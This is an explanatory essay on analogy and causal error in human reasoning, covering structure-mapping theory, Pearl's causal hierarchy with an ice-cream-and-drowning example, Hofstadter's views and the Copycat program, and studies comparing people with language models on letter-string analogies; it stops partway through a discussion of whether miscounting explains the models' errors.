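# Analogy and causal error in human reasoning, and whether machine-learning models make the same mistakes

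## Analogy, correlation and causation: the terms and the question

Analogical reasoning means using one situation to understand another that resembles it. Causal reasoning means trying to work out what brings about what, such as whether an aspirin stopped a headache or the headache would have passed anyway. People often do both at once, because they commonly guess what will happen next by recalling a similar case and expecting the same causes to apply. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter calls analogy the core of cognition.

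Psychologists have studied errors in analogical and causal reasoning for decades, mostly with small, controlled tasks. People mistake a surface resemblance for a deeper one, and they assume that when two things vary together, one causes the other. Researchers have since given many of the same tasks, or comparable ones, to machine-learning models, and the models have often made errors too. It is harder to say whether these are the same errors, and the answer depends on how we define some terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

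### Analogy

An analogy maps one situation onto another by matching their parts and the relations among those parts. The parts need not be alike. The psychologist Dedre Gentner writes in an encyclopedia entry, *Analogy* (2025), that the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements. The familiar situation is called the source, and the new one is called the target.

Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, use a bathtub to explain carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The tub is the source of the analogy. Its tap stands for emissions, its drain for whatever removes the gas from the air, and its water for the gas already there. A tub keeps filling as long as water runs in faster than it drains, so carbon dioxide should keep building up as long as emissions exceed removal. The analogy also shows, as people might otherwise miss, that a small cut in emissions may not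 lower the level of carbon dioxide, just as turning the tap down slightly may not lower the water in a tub with a slow drain.

The atmosphere looks nothing like a bathtub, but the two have relational similarity, which means that their parts are related in similar ways, above all in what causes what. Surface similarity is likeness in objects, words or setting. Gentner and Smith give the example of a dishwasher that looks like a clothes dryer but works quite differently, so a person who tried to repair one using knowledge of the other would soon be in trouble. Gentner notes that the two kinds of similarity often go together in ordinary life. One dishwasher, for example, resembles another both outside and inside. Surface similarity is therefore a cue that usually works, and this is part of the reason it misleads people.

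Any two situations have countless similarities and differences, so a theory of analogy has to explain which features people carry from one to the other. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed that people drop the attributes of single objects, try to keep relations between objects, and prefer relations that belong to a connected system. People told that the atom is like the solar system conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. They also infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, but not that it is hotter, because the sun's mass helps explain why the planets orbit it and its heat does not. The relations in such a system are often linked causally, as when the sun's attraction makes the planets revolve.

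The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the basic form of an argument from analogy: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too. The conclusion can be false even when the premises are true. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets were inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a compound with a structure like morphine's made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine, and guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on animals and then on people showed that the compound, meperidine, was an effective painkiller. The two arguments have the same form, but Schaumann's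 was stronger because a drug's chemical structure helps to determine what it does in the body, whereas having a moon does little to explain why a planet has life. The quality of an analogy therefore often depends on a causal judgment, which people can also get wrong.

### Why two things vary together

Two things are correlated when they vary together, so that knowing one helps to predict the other. Two events A and B are positively correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent: P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). A causal error is the mistake of treating a non-causal relation as causal, and correlations often lead to it.

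A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, makes the possibilities easier to see. *Fake Causality*, an essay on bad explanations from Read the Sequences, gives the example rain → wet sidewalk → slippery sidewalk. The arrows also show when one fact is evidence about another. A slippery sidewalk is evidence of rain, but someone who already knows the sidewalk is wet learns nothing more about the rain from hearing that it is slippery.

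If A and B correlate, A may cause B. The epidemiologist Maria Glymour lists four other explanations in the course slides *Introduction to Using Directed Acyclic Graphs*.

B may cause A instead, which is called reverse causation. Rain causes mud, but an ordinary equation relating the two can be read equally well in either direction. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019) remarks in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* that until a few decades ago scientists had no mathematical way to write that mud does not cause rain.

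A and B may share a cause, which statisticians call a confounder. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), a falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure produces both. If the barometer is broken and doesn't register the drop, a storm is just as likely.

Selection can also create a correlation, though less obviously. Glymour imagines that education and a certain gene both affect whether people live to 65, that the gene also affects dementia, and that education has no effect on dementia. A study then enrols people at 65. If education and the gene each help people survive, those who reach 65 with little education are more likely to have the form of the gene that aids survival, so education and dementia will correlate among the people enrolled. Survival here is a collider, a variable with two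 separate causes, drawn education → survival ← gene. Looking only at survivors creates a correlation between education and the gene that did not exist in the population at birth. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004), a paper in the journal *Epidemiology*, argues that various biases in medical studies share this structure.

The remaining explanation is chance. In a small sample, two unrelated things will sometimes rise and fall together, and more data will usually make the pattern go away. Some correlations persist, including one that fits under "chance" only loosely. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one tend to coincide with high values of the other, though no common cause seems to be involved. One reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that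 each year's reading depends heavily on the last, so the years are not independent draws and their correlation does not reveal an underlying probability.

*Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* suggests that people overestimate how often a correlation turns out to be causal, partly because two of the three simplest explanations (A causes B, B causes A, something else causes both) are causal links between A and B. It cites a 1987 analysis of government job programmes that compared ordinary statistical estimates with the results of randomized trials. For one programme, none of 12 estimates came reasonably close to the trial result, and for another, 4 of 12 did. These results are weak evidence for a general rate. The essay proposes that correlations are usually not causal because large causal networks contain far more indirect connections than direct ones. This is plausible, but the essay acknowledges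 that it is unproven.

### Ice cream and drowning

Ice cream sales and drownings rise together, and the weather explains both. In an invented example, ice cream sells well on 80 of 100 hot days and 20 of 100 cool days. Somebody drowns on 30% of the hot days and 10% of the cool days, regardless of how well ice cream sells.

| Weather | Sales | Days | Days with a drowning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | High | 80 | 24 |
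| Hot | Low | 20 | 6 |
| Cool | High | 20 | 2 |
| Cool | Low | 80 | 8 |

There was a drowning on 26 of the 100 days with high sales and on 14 of the 100 days with low sales, so P(drowning | high sales) = 0.26 and P(drowning | low sales) = 0.14. A lifeguard who could see only the sales figures would benefit from using them, since the estimated risk is nearly twice as high on high-sales days as on low-sales days.

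A town council that wants to prevent drownings needs to know instead how likely a drowning would be if the council set sales itself, for example by closing the stands on days chosen by lottery. Setting a variable this way is an intervention, written do(X), and the question is whether P(drowning | do(high sales)) differs from P(drowning | do(low sales)).

In the causal graph, heat has an arrow to sales and an arrow to drowning, and no arrow joins sales to drowning. An intervention removes the arrow from heat to sales, because the council now decides sales and the weather does not. Days with high sales are then no hotter than other days. To get the answer from the existing records, one takes the drowning rate within each kind of weather and averages the rates according to how common each kind of weather is overall:

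P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here Y is a drowning, X is sales and Z is the weather. For high sales, the sum is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.20. It is also 0.20 for low sales, so closing the stands would not prevent any drownings.

This formula, called the adjustment formula, differs from the ordinary conditional probability only in its weights. The figure of 0.26 comes from weighting the same two drowning rates by 0.8 and 0.2, because 80% of days with high sales were hot. The adjustment formula instead uses the shares among all days, 0.5 and 0.5. It works here because weather is the only thing that affects both sales and drownings. In general, according to Glymour, the variables adjusted for must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, and none of them may be an effect of X.

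To see why that last condition matters, suppose, absurdly, that selling ice cream warmed the air, so that the graph ran sales → heat → drowning. The table could be exactly the same. But high sales would now produce hot days 80% of the time, the risk under do(high sales) would be 0.26, and adjusting for heat would wrongly give 0.20. We can rule this graph out only because we know things about weather and ice cream that the 200 days of records do not contain.

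### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels. Each can be put to the ice cream example:

- **Seeing.** Sales were high today. How likely is it that someone drowned? (0.26)
- **Doing.** If the council makes sales high, how likely is a drowning? (0.20)
- **Imagining otherwise.** On one particular hot day sales were high and a swimmer drowned. Would that swimmer have drowned if the stands had stayed shut?

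The last question is a counterfactual. No experiment can answer it directly, because we cannot repeat the day with the stands closed. The answer has to come from a model of how the parts work. Here the answer is yes, because sales have no effect on drowning.

Answers at a higher level also supply answers at lower levels, but *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that for almost all systems, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. The absurd story about ice cream warming the air is a small example, because it fits the same observations as the sensible story but implies a different result for an intervention. More data of the same kind would not help decide between them, but assumptions about the causal graph can help.

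Pearl concluded from this in 2019 that machine-learning systems that work only from associations cannot reason about new actions or about explanations. The argument is hard to dispute for a system that receives only records like the ice cream table. Its implications are less clear for a model that learns from text, because that text contains many reports of experiments and statements about what causes what. Researchers cannot predict from the theorem how well such a model will answer a causal question, so they have to test it.

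### What counts as the same mistake

A statistical learner is a system that fits patterns in examples. Most of those discussed here are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little until the outputs match the examples. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, and its developers then train it further to answer requests. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning models became common only around the start of 2025, and many published comparisons with people are older.

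The question "do models make the same mistake as people?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Does the model err on the task?
2. Does it err on the same items, and in the same direction, as people?
3. Does the error come from the same source?

Studies usually report error rates, which are relevant only to the first question. Suppose a test has 20 questions, each describing two things that vary together and asking whether one causes the other. The right answer is yes for ten and no for the other ten. People get five wrong, each time answering yes when a confounder explains the correlation. A model also gets five wrong, but each time it answers no when one thing does cause the other, perhaps because it has learned to reply that correlation is not causation. Both score 75%, but they share no errors and are biased in opposite directions.

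Some overlap in their errors, however, would prove little, because two reasoners who each miss a quarter of the questions independently will both miss about 6% of them by chance. Overlap well beyond that could still mean only that some questions are hard for anyone.

Now suppose the model misses exactly the five questions that people miss. The people may have failed to think of a confounding third variable. The model may have relied on wording, if those questions pair words that its training text often joins with "causes". Such wording is called a shortcut when it leads to the right answer, because it lets a model pass a test without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. On these five questions it leads to the wrong answer. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by changing the questions. Naming the third variable should help the people. Replacing the familiar words with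 invented ones should help the model, but would help people who overlooked the variable much less.

Language models complicate this further because they learn from text written by people who make the error themselves. A model might repeat a common human mistake because it appeared in that text, without going through anything like the process that led people to it. A person and a model might also get different questions wrong through the same process. Both might judge new cases by their surface similarity to old ones, but disagree about which cases look alike because they have learned from different examples.

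## Hofstadter's claim that analogy is the core of cognition

Douglas Hofstadter, who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), argued that in human thought "analogy is everything, or very nearly so" (Hofstadter, 2001). Cognitive scientists usually treat analogy as part of reasoning and problem-solving, which Hofstadter considered far from the core of thought. He proposed that every concept is a tightly packed bundle of analogies, and that thinking consists of moving from one bundle to another by analogy. He later developed the idea in a book with the psychologist Emmanuel Sander.

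### Recognition as an inexact match

People in an unfamiliar lift press a button they have never seen before and hardly notice doing it. Hofstadter and Sander (2013), in *Surfaces and Essences*, count this as an analogy. The source is a memory of many earlier buttons, and the target is the one on the wall. No two buttons are exactly alike, and neither are two dogs or two quarrels, so categorizing anything requires an approximate match between something old and something new. Hofstadter and Sander hold that this matching is analogy.

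The category can be a kind of situation as well as a kind of object. Hofstadter imagines reading a newspaper report about one group violently expelling another from a region and thinking of the phrase "ethnic cleansing", although the report never uses it. He would have had the same thought if he had heard the report read aloud. He calls this high-level perception. His research group's *FARG Research Overview*, from the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, describes a continuum from recognising the colour red, through recognising a mess in the back seat of a car, to recognising a mess in a friend's romance.

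Categories are useful because they lead people to expect things they cannot see. Someone who recognises a cat expects it to purr and perhaps to scratch, and someone who sees a dog's tail knock a glass off a table expects the glass to break. Hofstadter and Sander call each such expectation an inference. They use the word more loosely than logicians do, to mean any new element that becomes active in the mind, whether or not it is correct.

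### Chunking and the word "shadow"

People build concepts by chunking, which means combining small concepts into bigger ones, which can then be combined themselves. An experienced chess player remembers a position much better than a beginner does because the experienced player sees a few meaningful groups of pieces instead of scattered ones. Hofstadter guesses that chunking also explains why people remember nothing from babyhood, because a baby's concepts are too small to hold a whole event. Years may also seem to speed up with age because adults divide each year into fewer, larger chunks. If the nth year of life feels 1/n as long as the first, the 70th will seem to pass twice as fast as the 35th, though Hofstadter says he gave the figures for entertainment.

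Some chunks have no name. As a young man, Hofstadter had arranged to meet a friend in the Danish village of Frederikssund without choosing a spot. He spent an hour or two at the tip of a very long pier, hoping that the friend would see him there, although they were more likely to run into each other in the streets. Some fifteen years later, he was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. The obvious arrangements failed, so he tried words beginning with a silent k, as in "kn". Just as he realised that this clever idea would probably fail too, he remembered the pier. The two situations have almost no surface similarity, but in both he had relied on a romantic long shot and was beginning to lose hope.

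Hofstadter built a general account of thinking from cases like this. Something in the present situation brings a chunk from long-term memory into short-term memory. The thinker partly unpacks the chunk, notices something in it, and is reminded of another. This resembles the old theory that one idea simply leads to another by association. Hofstadter answers that his account is more specific, because it involves moving chunks between two kinds of memory and unpacking them, with results that depend on what the person has just been thinking about.

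His best example of a concept as a bundle of analogies is the word "shadow". English distinguishes it from "shade", which cattle seek on a hot day, but many languages do not. The desert east of Oregon's Cascade mountains lies in a rain shadow. Similarly, the green patch under a tree after a snowfall is a snow shadow. Countries can also live in the shadow of a war. Hofstadter extends this idea by comparing births to a stream of light or snowflakes. A war's deaths obstruct the stream, so decades later there are fewer people than there would have been.

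| Kind of shadow | What flows | What blocks it | Where less arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shadow | Light | A solid body | A dark patch |
| Rain shadow | Rain | A mountain range | Dry land beyond the mountains |
| Snow shadow | Snow | A tree | A green patch |
| Population shadow | Births | Deaths in a war | Smaller later generations |

These four uses share a causal pattern, which makes them relationally similar in the sense used earlier. Other uses fit the pattern less well. A man who has recovered from cancer may be "out of the shadow" of the disease, but it is hard to say what the cancer was blocking. Hofstadter accepts this because he thinks every human category is blurry and has no definition that covers all its members.

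### Naive analogies

Hofstadter and Sander introduce their account of error with the story of a four-year-old boy who watches his father shave and concludes that the shaving cream dissolves the hair. He has seen other things dissolve in water, and the razor looks to him like a scraper, so he assumes that it only wipes the cream away. A chemistry teacher retells the story in *Naïve Analogies* (2023). A naive analogy is a likeness to something simple and familiar. Such analogies "have a certain limited domain in which they are correct", and people keep them for years because they work there. People make mistakes when they apply them elsewhere.

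Hofstadter and Sander add that schooling seldom removes a naive analogy. It mostly teaches students when not to use it, so they keep both the old idea and the new one. Chemistry teachers see this in students who picture atoms as hard balls and bonds as sticks, like the models in their textbooks. Both pictures are useful up to a point. Hofstadter and Sander think it is fortunate that such ideas survive, because people would be helpless in everyday life without them.

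The boy's mistake is also a causal error. Cream and razor always appear together, so "the cream removes the hair" and "the blade removes the hair" fit every shave he has watched equally well. He could find out which is true by intervening, for instance by getting his father to wipe the cream off with a towel instead of shaving. Hofstadter and Sander explain well why the wrong answer appealed to him, but their account is less useful for predicting errors, because people often discover the limits of a naive analogy only when it fails.

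### Likeness and cause

The philosopher David Hume connected likeness with cause in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that someone who had never seen one billiard ball hit another could not work out by reason alone what the second ball would do. Only experience can teach this, but experience covers only past cases. We expect today's loaf to nourish us because it looks like the bread that nourished us yesterday. "From causes which appear similar we expect similar effects," Hume wrote. He could find no argument to justify this expectation. We can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf will fail to nourish us, and anyone who replies that nature has been regular so far is already assuming that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that habit leads us to expect the effect, and later in the book he wrote that all reasoning about matters of fact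 rests on "a species of Analogy".

On Hofstadter and Sander's view, causal judgment is much like other categorization. Someone who sees a glass fall classes it with earlier falling glasses, and the expectation that it will break comes with the category. They do not share Hume's worry about whether such expectations are justified. They argue that everyone relies all day on small analogies between one lift and another or one grocery shop and another, and that we would not have survived if these often misled us. This is a fair argument that likeness is a good guide in familiar settings, but it does not help anyone choose between two likenesses that suggest different effects. Hume had noticed that problem, and wrote that eggs look as alike as anything does, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. People need many cases to learn which resemblances go with which effects.

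Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward would object that even many cases may not be enough, because both hold that causal knowledge concerns what would happen under an intervention. In the ice cream example, if the council raises sales by decree, the days that follow will resemble earlier high-sales days in their sales but not in their heat. The council can tell which resemblance matters only if it already knows that heat affects drowning and ice cream does not.

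A defender of Hofstadter has two good replies. First, people remember what they have done as well as what they have seen. The lift passenger has pressed many buttons and felt many lifts move, so a match to those memories does predict the result of an intervention. Second, the council could use a better analogy. People know that holding up a barometer's needle would not prevent a storm. If the council maps ice cream sales onto the needle and heat onto air pressure, it will correctly conclude that closing the stands would not prevent drownings. In both replies, however, the analogy carries over causal knowledge that somebody already had. Analogy may therefore explain how people apply causal knowledge to new situations without explaining how they acquired it.

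Psychologists disagree about whether causal analogies need different mental processes from other analogies. Gentner notes that Lee and Holyoak argued in 2008 that they do, because people can use causes to predict whether something will happen in the target. Those who favour a single process reply that people draw inferences from causal, perceptual and mathematical analogies in the same pattern.

### Is everything an analogy?

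Hofstadter's research group writes that making an analogy is "nothing more and nothing less than recognizing" what something most centrally is. Critics can fairly ask what would then count as thinking without analogy. If recognising a table is already an analogy, the thesis seems true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Hofstadter had partly conceded this in 2001, when he admitted that his view might be overly ambitious and even "somewhat wrong". He compared it to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which contributed to science mostly by getting readers to see familiar facts differently. A new way of seeing can be valuable without being testable, but it then gives no reason to reject a more specific theory.

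Hofstadter and Sander do make one falsifiable claim, that a single mechanism does everything from recognising a table to making a scientific discovery. Gentner and the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus believe that analogy is a narrower process, in which people align the relations in one situation with those in another. In *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998), they and their colleagues call Hofstadter's alternative "too vague to be useful as a technical proposal".

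Their own proposal is a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine. It takes two descriptions, a source and a target, each a list of statements about objects and relations. The program first pairs statements that contain the same relation, then discards pairings that would match one thing in the source with two in the target. It combines the remaining pairs into a few overall mappings and ranks highest those in which many relations are connected to one another. It then finds statements in the source that connect to the mapping but have no counterpart in the target, and outputs them as possible inferences about the target.

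Hofstadter objected that the program's users do the hardest part when they write the descriptions, because most of the work of finding an analogy is deciding what matters in a situation. He complained that a similar approach reduced each situation to "a tiny, frozen caricature of itself". He and his colleagues argued that perceiving and comparing cannot be separated, even in principle.

Forbus and colleagues accept that perception and comparison affect each other. In an experiment they cite, people said an ambiguous drawing of a creature's hand had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged hand, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. Forbus and colleagues think the two processes could alternate, with a rough first look, then a comparison, then a second look guided by that comparison. They also answer that some of their descriptions came from other programs,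 and that Hofstadter was open to the same criticism. Copycat, a program for letter puzzles that he developed with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, relied on numbers that its designers had set by hand.

Research on memory gives a stronger reason to separate the processes. People are fairly good at matching relations between two situations in front of them, but when they search their memory for a similar case, they mostly find one that shares surface features. Forbus and colleagues describe this search as "a stupider, more surface driven, less structurally sensitive process". It would be strange for one mechanism to work so differently in the two tasks. Hofstadter and Sander replied that laboratory tests, in which people memorise stories and later try to recall them, are too unlike ordinary life.

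Trench and Minervino tested that reply in 2015, in a study that Gentner describes. They used popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that participants had already seen. Participants read about a situation analogous to one in a film and had to come up with a persuasive analogy for it. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Surface similarity therefore matters a great deal even for memories that people acquired in the normal way. Hofstadter's memory of the pier came to mind without that help. The 30% suggests that such cases are not freakish, but one anecdote cannot show how common they are. On this evidence, retrieving a case and mapping it are probably different processes. Recognising a table may still involve the same kind of mapping as an explicit analogy, which is closer to Hofstadter's main claim.

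### Hofstadter and Mitchell on machines

Hofstadter's opinion of neural networks has changed a good deal. In 2001 he rejected the idea, which he associated with neural-network theories, that thinking is only a pattern of simultaneous activity among concepts in long-term memory. He thought this could not produce the richness of human thought. In 2013 he and Sander called computer "thoughts" "extremely fragile, brittle, and limited", and blamed the lack of categorisation through analogy. For example, they said, search engines could find the phrase "in good faith" but not pages about the idea. He later criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong.

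Hofstadter explained his change of mind to the podcast host Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode from 29 June 2023. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced random sentences, and had wondered why its words meant nothing while his own had meaning. He decided that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. ChatGPT still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (for n = 1 the number is 4). But so much of its output was coherent, he said, that "I have to start assigning meaning to the symbols that they're using". He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, and that ideas implied thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far down it the systems were.

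The design of the models surprised him too. While a language model computes its next word, signals pass through the network in only one direction. In a passage that appears in a comment on the LessWrong post, Hofstadter said he would never have expected "deep thinking" to come out of such a network. The speed of progress had also caught him off guard, and *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him describing "a sense of terror akin to an oncoming tsunami".

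He still did not trust the models. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes a statement in which he called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities about the world. The two positions are compatible, since a speaker can mean something and still be wrong.

Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, believed that self-reference would be the secret of artificial intelligence. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) observes that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, although nobody had to build self-reference into them. They can discuss themselves anyway, as a by-product of their training. Training may similarly have given language models a mechanism for analogy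 like the ones in Hofstadter's programs, although developers did not build one in. Only tests of the models can show whether it did.

Melanie Mitchell, now at the Santa Fe Institute, is more doubtful about large language models than Hofstadter was in 2023. She told the writer Benjamin Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that coping with novelty takes something like a "world model", or a collection of them, and that analogy is very much part of this. She did not think large language models had that capacity yet. She was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought having one makes learning more efficient.

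AI has since helped make breakthroughs in mathematics, so models can evidently handle some kinds of novelty, and Mitchell's doubt is more plausible for less well-defined situations. She discussed those breakthroughs in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), where she described AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms and said that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they also study minds unlike their own. One of her cautionary examples is a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unintended movements by the people asking the questions.

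## Letter-string and word analogies: Copycat, people and language models

Suppose abc changes to abd. What would the same change do to ijk? Almost everyone answers ijl, because they take the change to mean "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The puzzle is harder with xyz, because no letter follows z.

Hofstadter thought analogy is the core of cognition, and he invented these puzzles, known as letter-string analogies, to study that idea in a world small enough for a computer program to handle. Researchers have since given similar puzzles to hundreds of people and to a series of language models.

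### Why xyz has several good answers

Even the ijk problem has other possible answers. Someone could answer ijd by the rule "end with d", ijk by the rule "change every c to d" (ijk has no c), or abd by the rule "turn any string into abd". All three rules fit the example. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1994), in *The Copycat Project*, call such answers "smart-alecky" and report that even the people who suggest them find them less convincing. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, admits that she may not persuade a determined supporter of ijd, and jokes that anyone who truly preferred it would not have survived the Pleistocene.

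The literal rule becomes less attractive when the target has a structure of its own. Changing only the last letter of iijjkk gives iijjkl, but most people prefer iijjll, which changes the last pair. For kji most people answer lji, because the alphabetical order there runs from right to left. In the first case they replace "letter" in the rule with "group of letters", and in the second they replace "rightmost" with "leftmost". Hofstadter and Mitchell call this switch to a related concept slippage, and they think it happens only when something in the problem creates pressure for it. For ijk, hjk would be a bizarre answer because there is no reason to read the string backwards.

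With xyz the usual rule cannot apply at all, and people get around this in different ways.

| Answer | Rule |
|---|---|
| xya | Treat the alphabet as a circle, so that a follows z |
| xy | Replace z with nothing |
| xyd | Replace the last letter with d |
| xyy | Use the letter before z, since none comes after it |
| wyz | Replace the first letter with the one before it |

Most people answer xya. Hofstadter and Mitchell prized wyz, which treats the two strings as mirror images. Since abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz stops at the end, a corresponds to z, and c corresponds to x. In the example, c became d, one step further from a, so x should become w, one step further from z. Mitchell writes that many people find this answer insightful, whether or not they thought of it themselves. It also preserves more of the connected relations in the example than the other answers do,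 so it should appeal to followers of Gentner's theory too.

### How Copycat works

Copycat has to find such answers without anyone telling it which concepts matter in a given problem. It stores the order of the 26 letters but not their shapes or sounds, and it rarely counts above three. Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately made its alphabet linear instead of circular, so a does not follow z. This rules out the answer xya and forces the program to deal with getting stuck.

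Copycat's long-term memory is a network of about 60 concepts called the Slipnet, which includes "successor", "leftmost" and "opposite". Each concept has an activation level that rises when the concept seems relevant, spreads to its neighbours and then fades. The distances between concepts also change during a run, and the closer two concepts are, the more easily Copycat can substitute one for the other. Hofstadter and Mitchell gave each concept a fixed depth, according to how abstract it is. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts have more influence once active, because people tend to treat the less obvious features of a situation as its essence.

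Copycat holds the strings in a short-term memory called the Workspace. Small pieces of code called codelets work on them, each doing one tiny job. One codelet might link b to its successor, c, while another groups a, b and c together or proposes that the c in abc corresponds to the k in ijk. Codelets can also break up what others have built. The program picks codelets from a pool partly at random, so it can explore many readings of a problem at once without putting equal effort into each. Mitchell compares this to ants looking for food, most of which follow the strongest scent trails while a few keep wandering.

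A number called the temperature controls how random the program's choices are. It also measures how well the program has organised the problem so far, as Mitchell and Hofstadter explain in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*. At the start of a run there are no links or groups, so the temperature is high and the program will try almost anything. As codelets build structures that fit together, the temperature falls and the program's choices become less random.

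A run on xyz that ends in wyz goes roughly as follows:

1. Codelets link up the letters within each string and match a with x, b with y and c with z.
2. The program forms the rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor" and tries it on z, which has no successor.
3. The temperature jumps, so existing matches break up more easily and unlikely ones get a chance.
4. The trouble with z activates the concept "last in the alphabet", and the activation spreads to "first in the alphabet", which describes a.
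5. A codelet matches a with z. This makes it easier for "rightmost" to slip into "leftmost" and for "successor" to slip into "predecessor".
6. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", and the program outputs wyz.

Other runs end differently, because chance affects every step.

Burns and Holyoak (1994) argued that a rival program, ACME, was in some respects more flexible than Copycat and worked in many domains. Hofstadter and Mitchell intended Copycat's letters to stand for other things, so that "successor" could represent any relation, such as "neighbour of" or "employed by". This may be a good reason to study letters, but a program that handles only letters cannot show that the same design would work for those other relations.

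### GPT-3 and the altered alphabets

Copycat's designers chose its concepts by hand, but nobody did that for GPT-3. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave GPT-3 and 57 students a new set of letter-string problems. The problems involved six kinds of change:

- adding the next letter to a sequence
- replacing the last letter with its successor
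- replacing the first letter with its predecessor
- removing a repeated letter
- correcting a letter that is out of place
- sorting the letters.

Some problems also required one or more "generalizations", such as carrying the change over to numbers or to a reversed string.

Overall, GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students'. It also did well when the change had to carry over from letters to words, as in "cold cool warm", where the analogous answer is "cold cool hot". Its accuracy across the different kinds of problem correlated with the students' (r = 0.7), so similar problems were hard for both, though this doesn't show that they gave the same wrong answers. GPT-3 was somewhat sensitive to format and did worse when the researchers wrote a problem as a full sentence.

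GPT-3's training text contained the ordinary alphabet many times, and critics suspected that it was relying on familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response: Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, scrambled the alphabet and used larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did poorly. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, then compared models with people more systematically. One of their altered alphabets swaps b and u, so it begins a u c d and later has r s t b v. If efg becomes efh, rst should become rsb. A person or model that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer rsu.

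Lewis and Mitchell altered the ordinary alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven different alphabets for each number, and also made up alphabets of symbols. They tested 136 people, each on 14 problems, and three OpenAI models. People answered 75.3% of the problems correctly across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People did about as well on the altered alphabets as on the ordinary one. The models did worse on the altered alphabets, and worse still on the symbols.

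The mistakes differed as well. Lewis and Mitchell hand-sorted 184 wrong answers from people and about 160 from each of two models. The examples below are answers to "abcd becomes abce; what does ijkl become?", where the expected answer is ijkm.

| Kind of wrong answer | Example | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows another rule that fits the example | ijke | 38.6% | 22.0% | 5.8% |
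| Follows a rule that does not fit the example | ijklm | 14.7% | 32.7% | 31.0% |
| Related to the target, but with no clear rule | ijkq | 34.2% | 42.7% | 55.5% |
| Unrelated to the target, with no clear rule | zyxb | 12.5% | 2.7% | 7.7% |

These older models made errors more often than people did, and their errors were of different kinds. When people used a rule that did not fit, they had mostly confused one kind of change with another, for instance by adding a letter instead of replacing one. The models sometimes went back to the ordinary alphabet, reversed the target or repeated it, which very few people did.

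People also do badly on some problems, however. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a larger study by Lewis and Mitchell with 263 participants, added problems that required generalisations. When a problem required three generalisations, human accuracy was only 26.0%, against 19.5% for GPT-4, and both did badly whichever alphabet they used. On simpler problems, *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) found that children and adults easily carried letter-string analogies over to unfamiliar alphabets, while the language models tested did not.

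### Was the trouble only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offered another explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. An altered alphabet requires the solver to work out each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. GPT-4 might therefore be able to reason by analogy but miscount the letters' positions.

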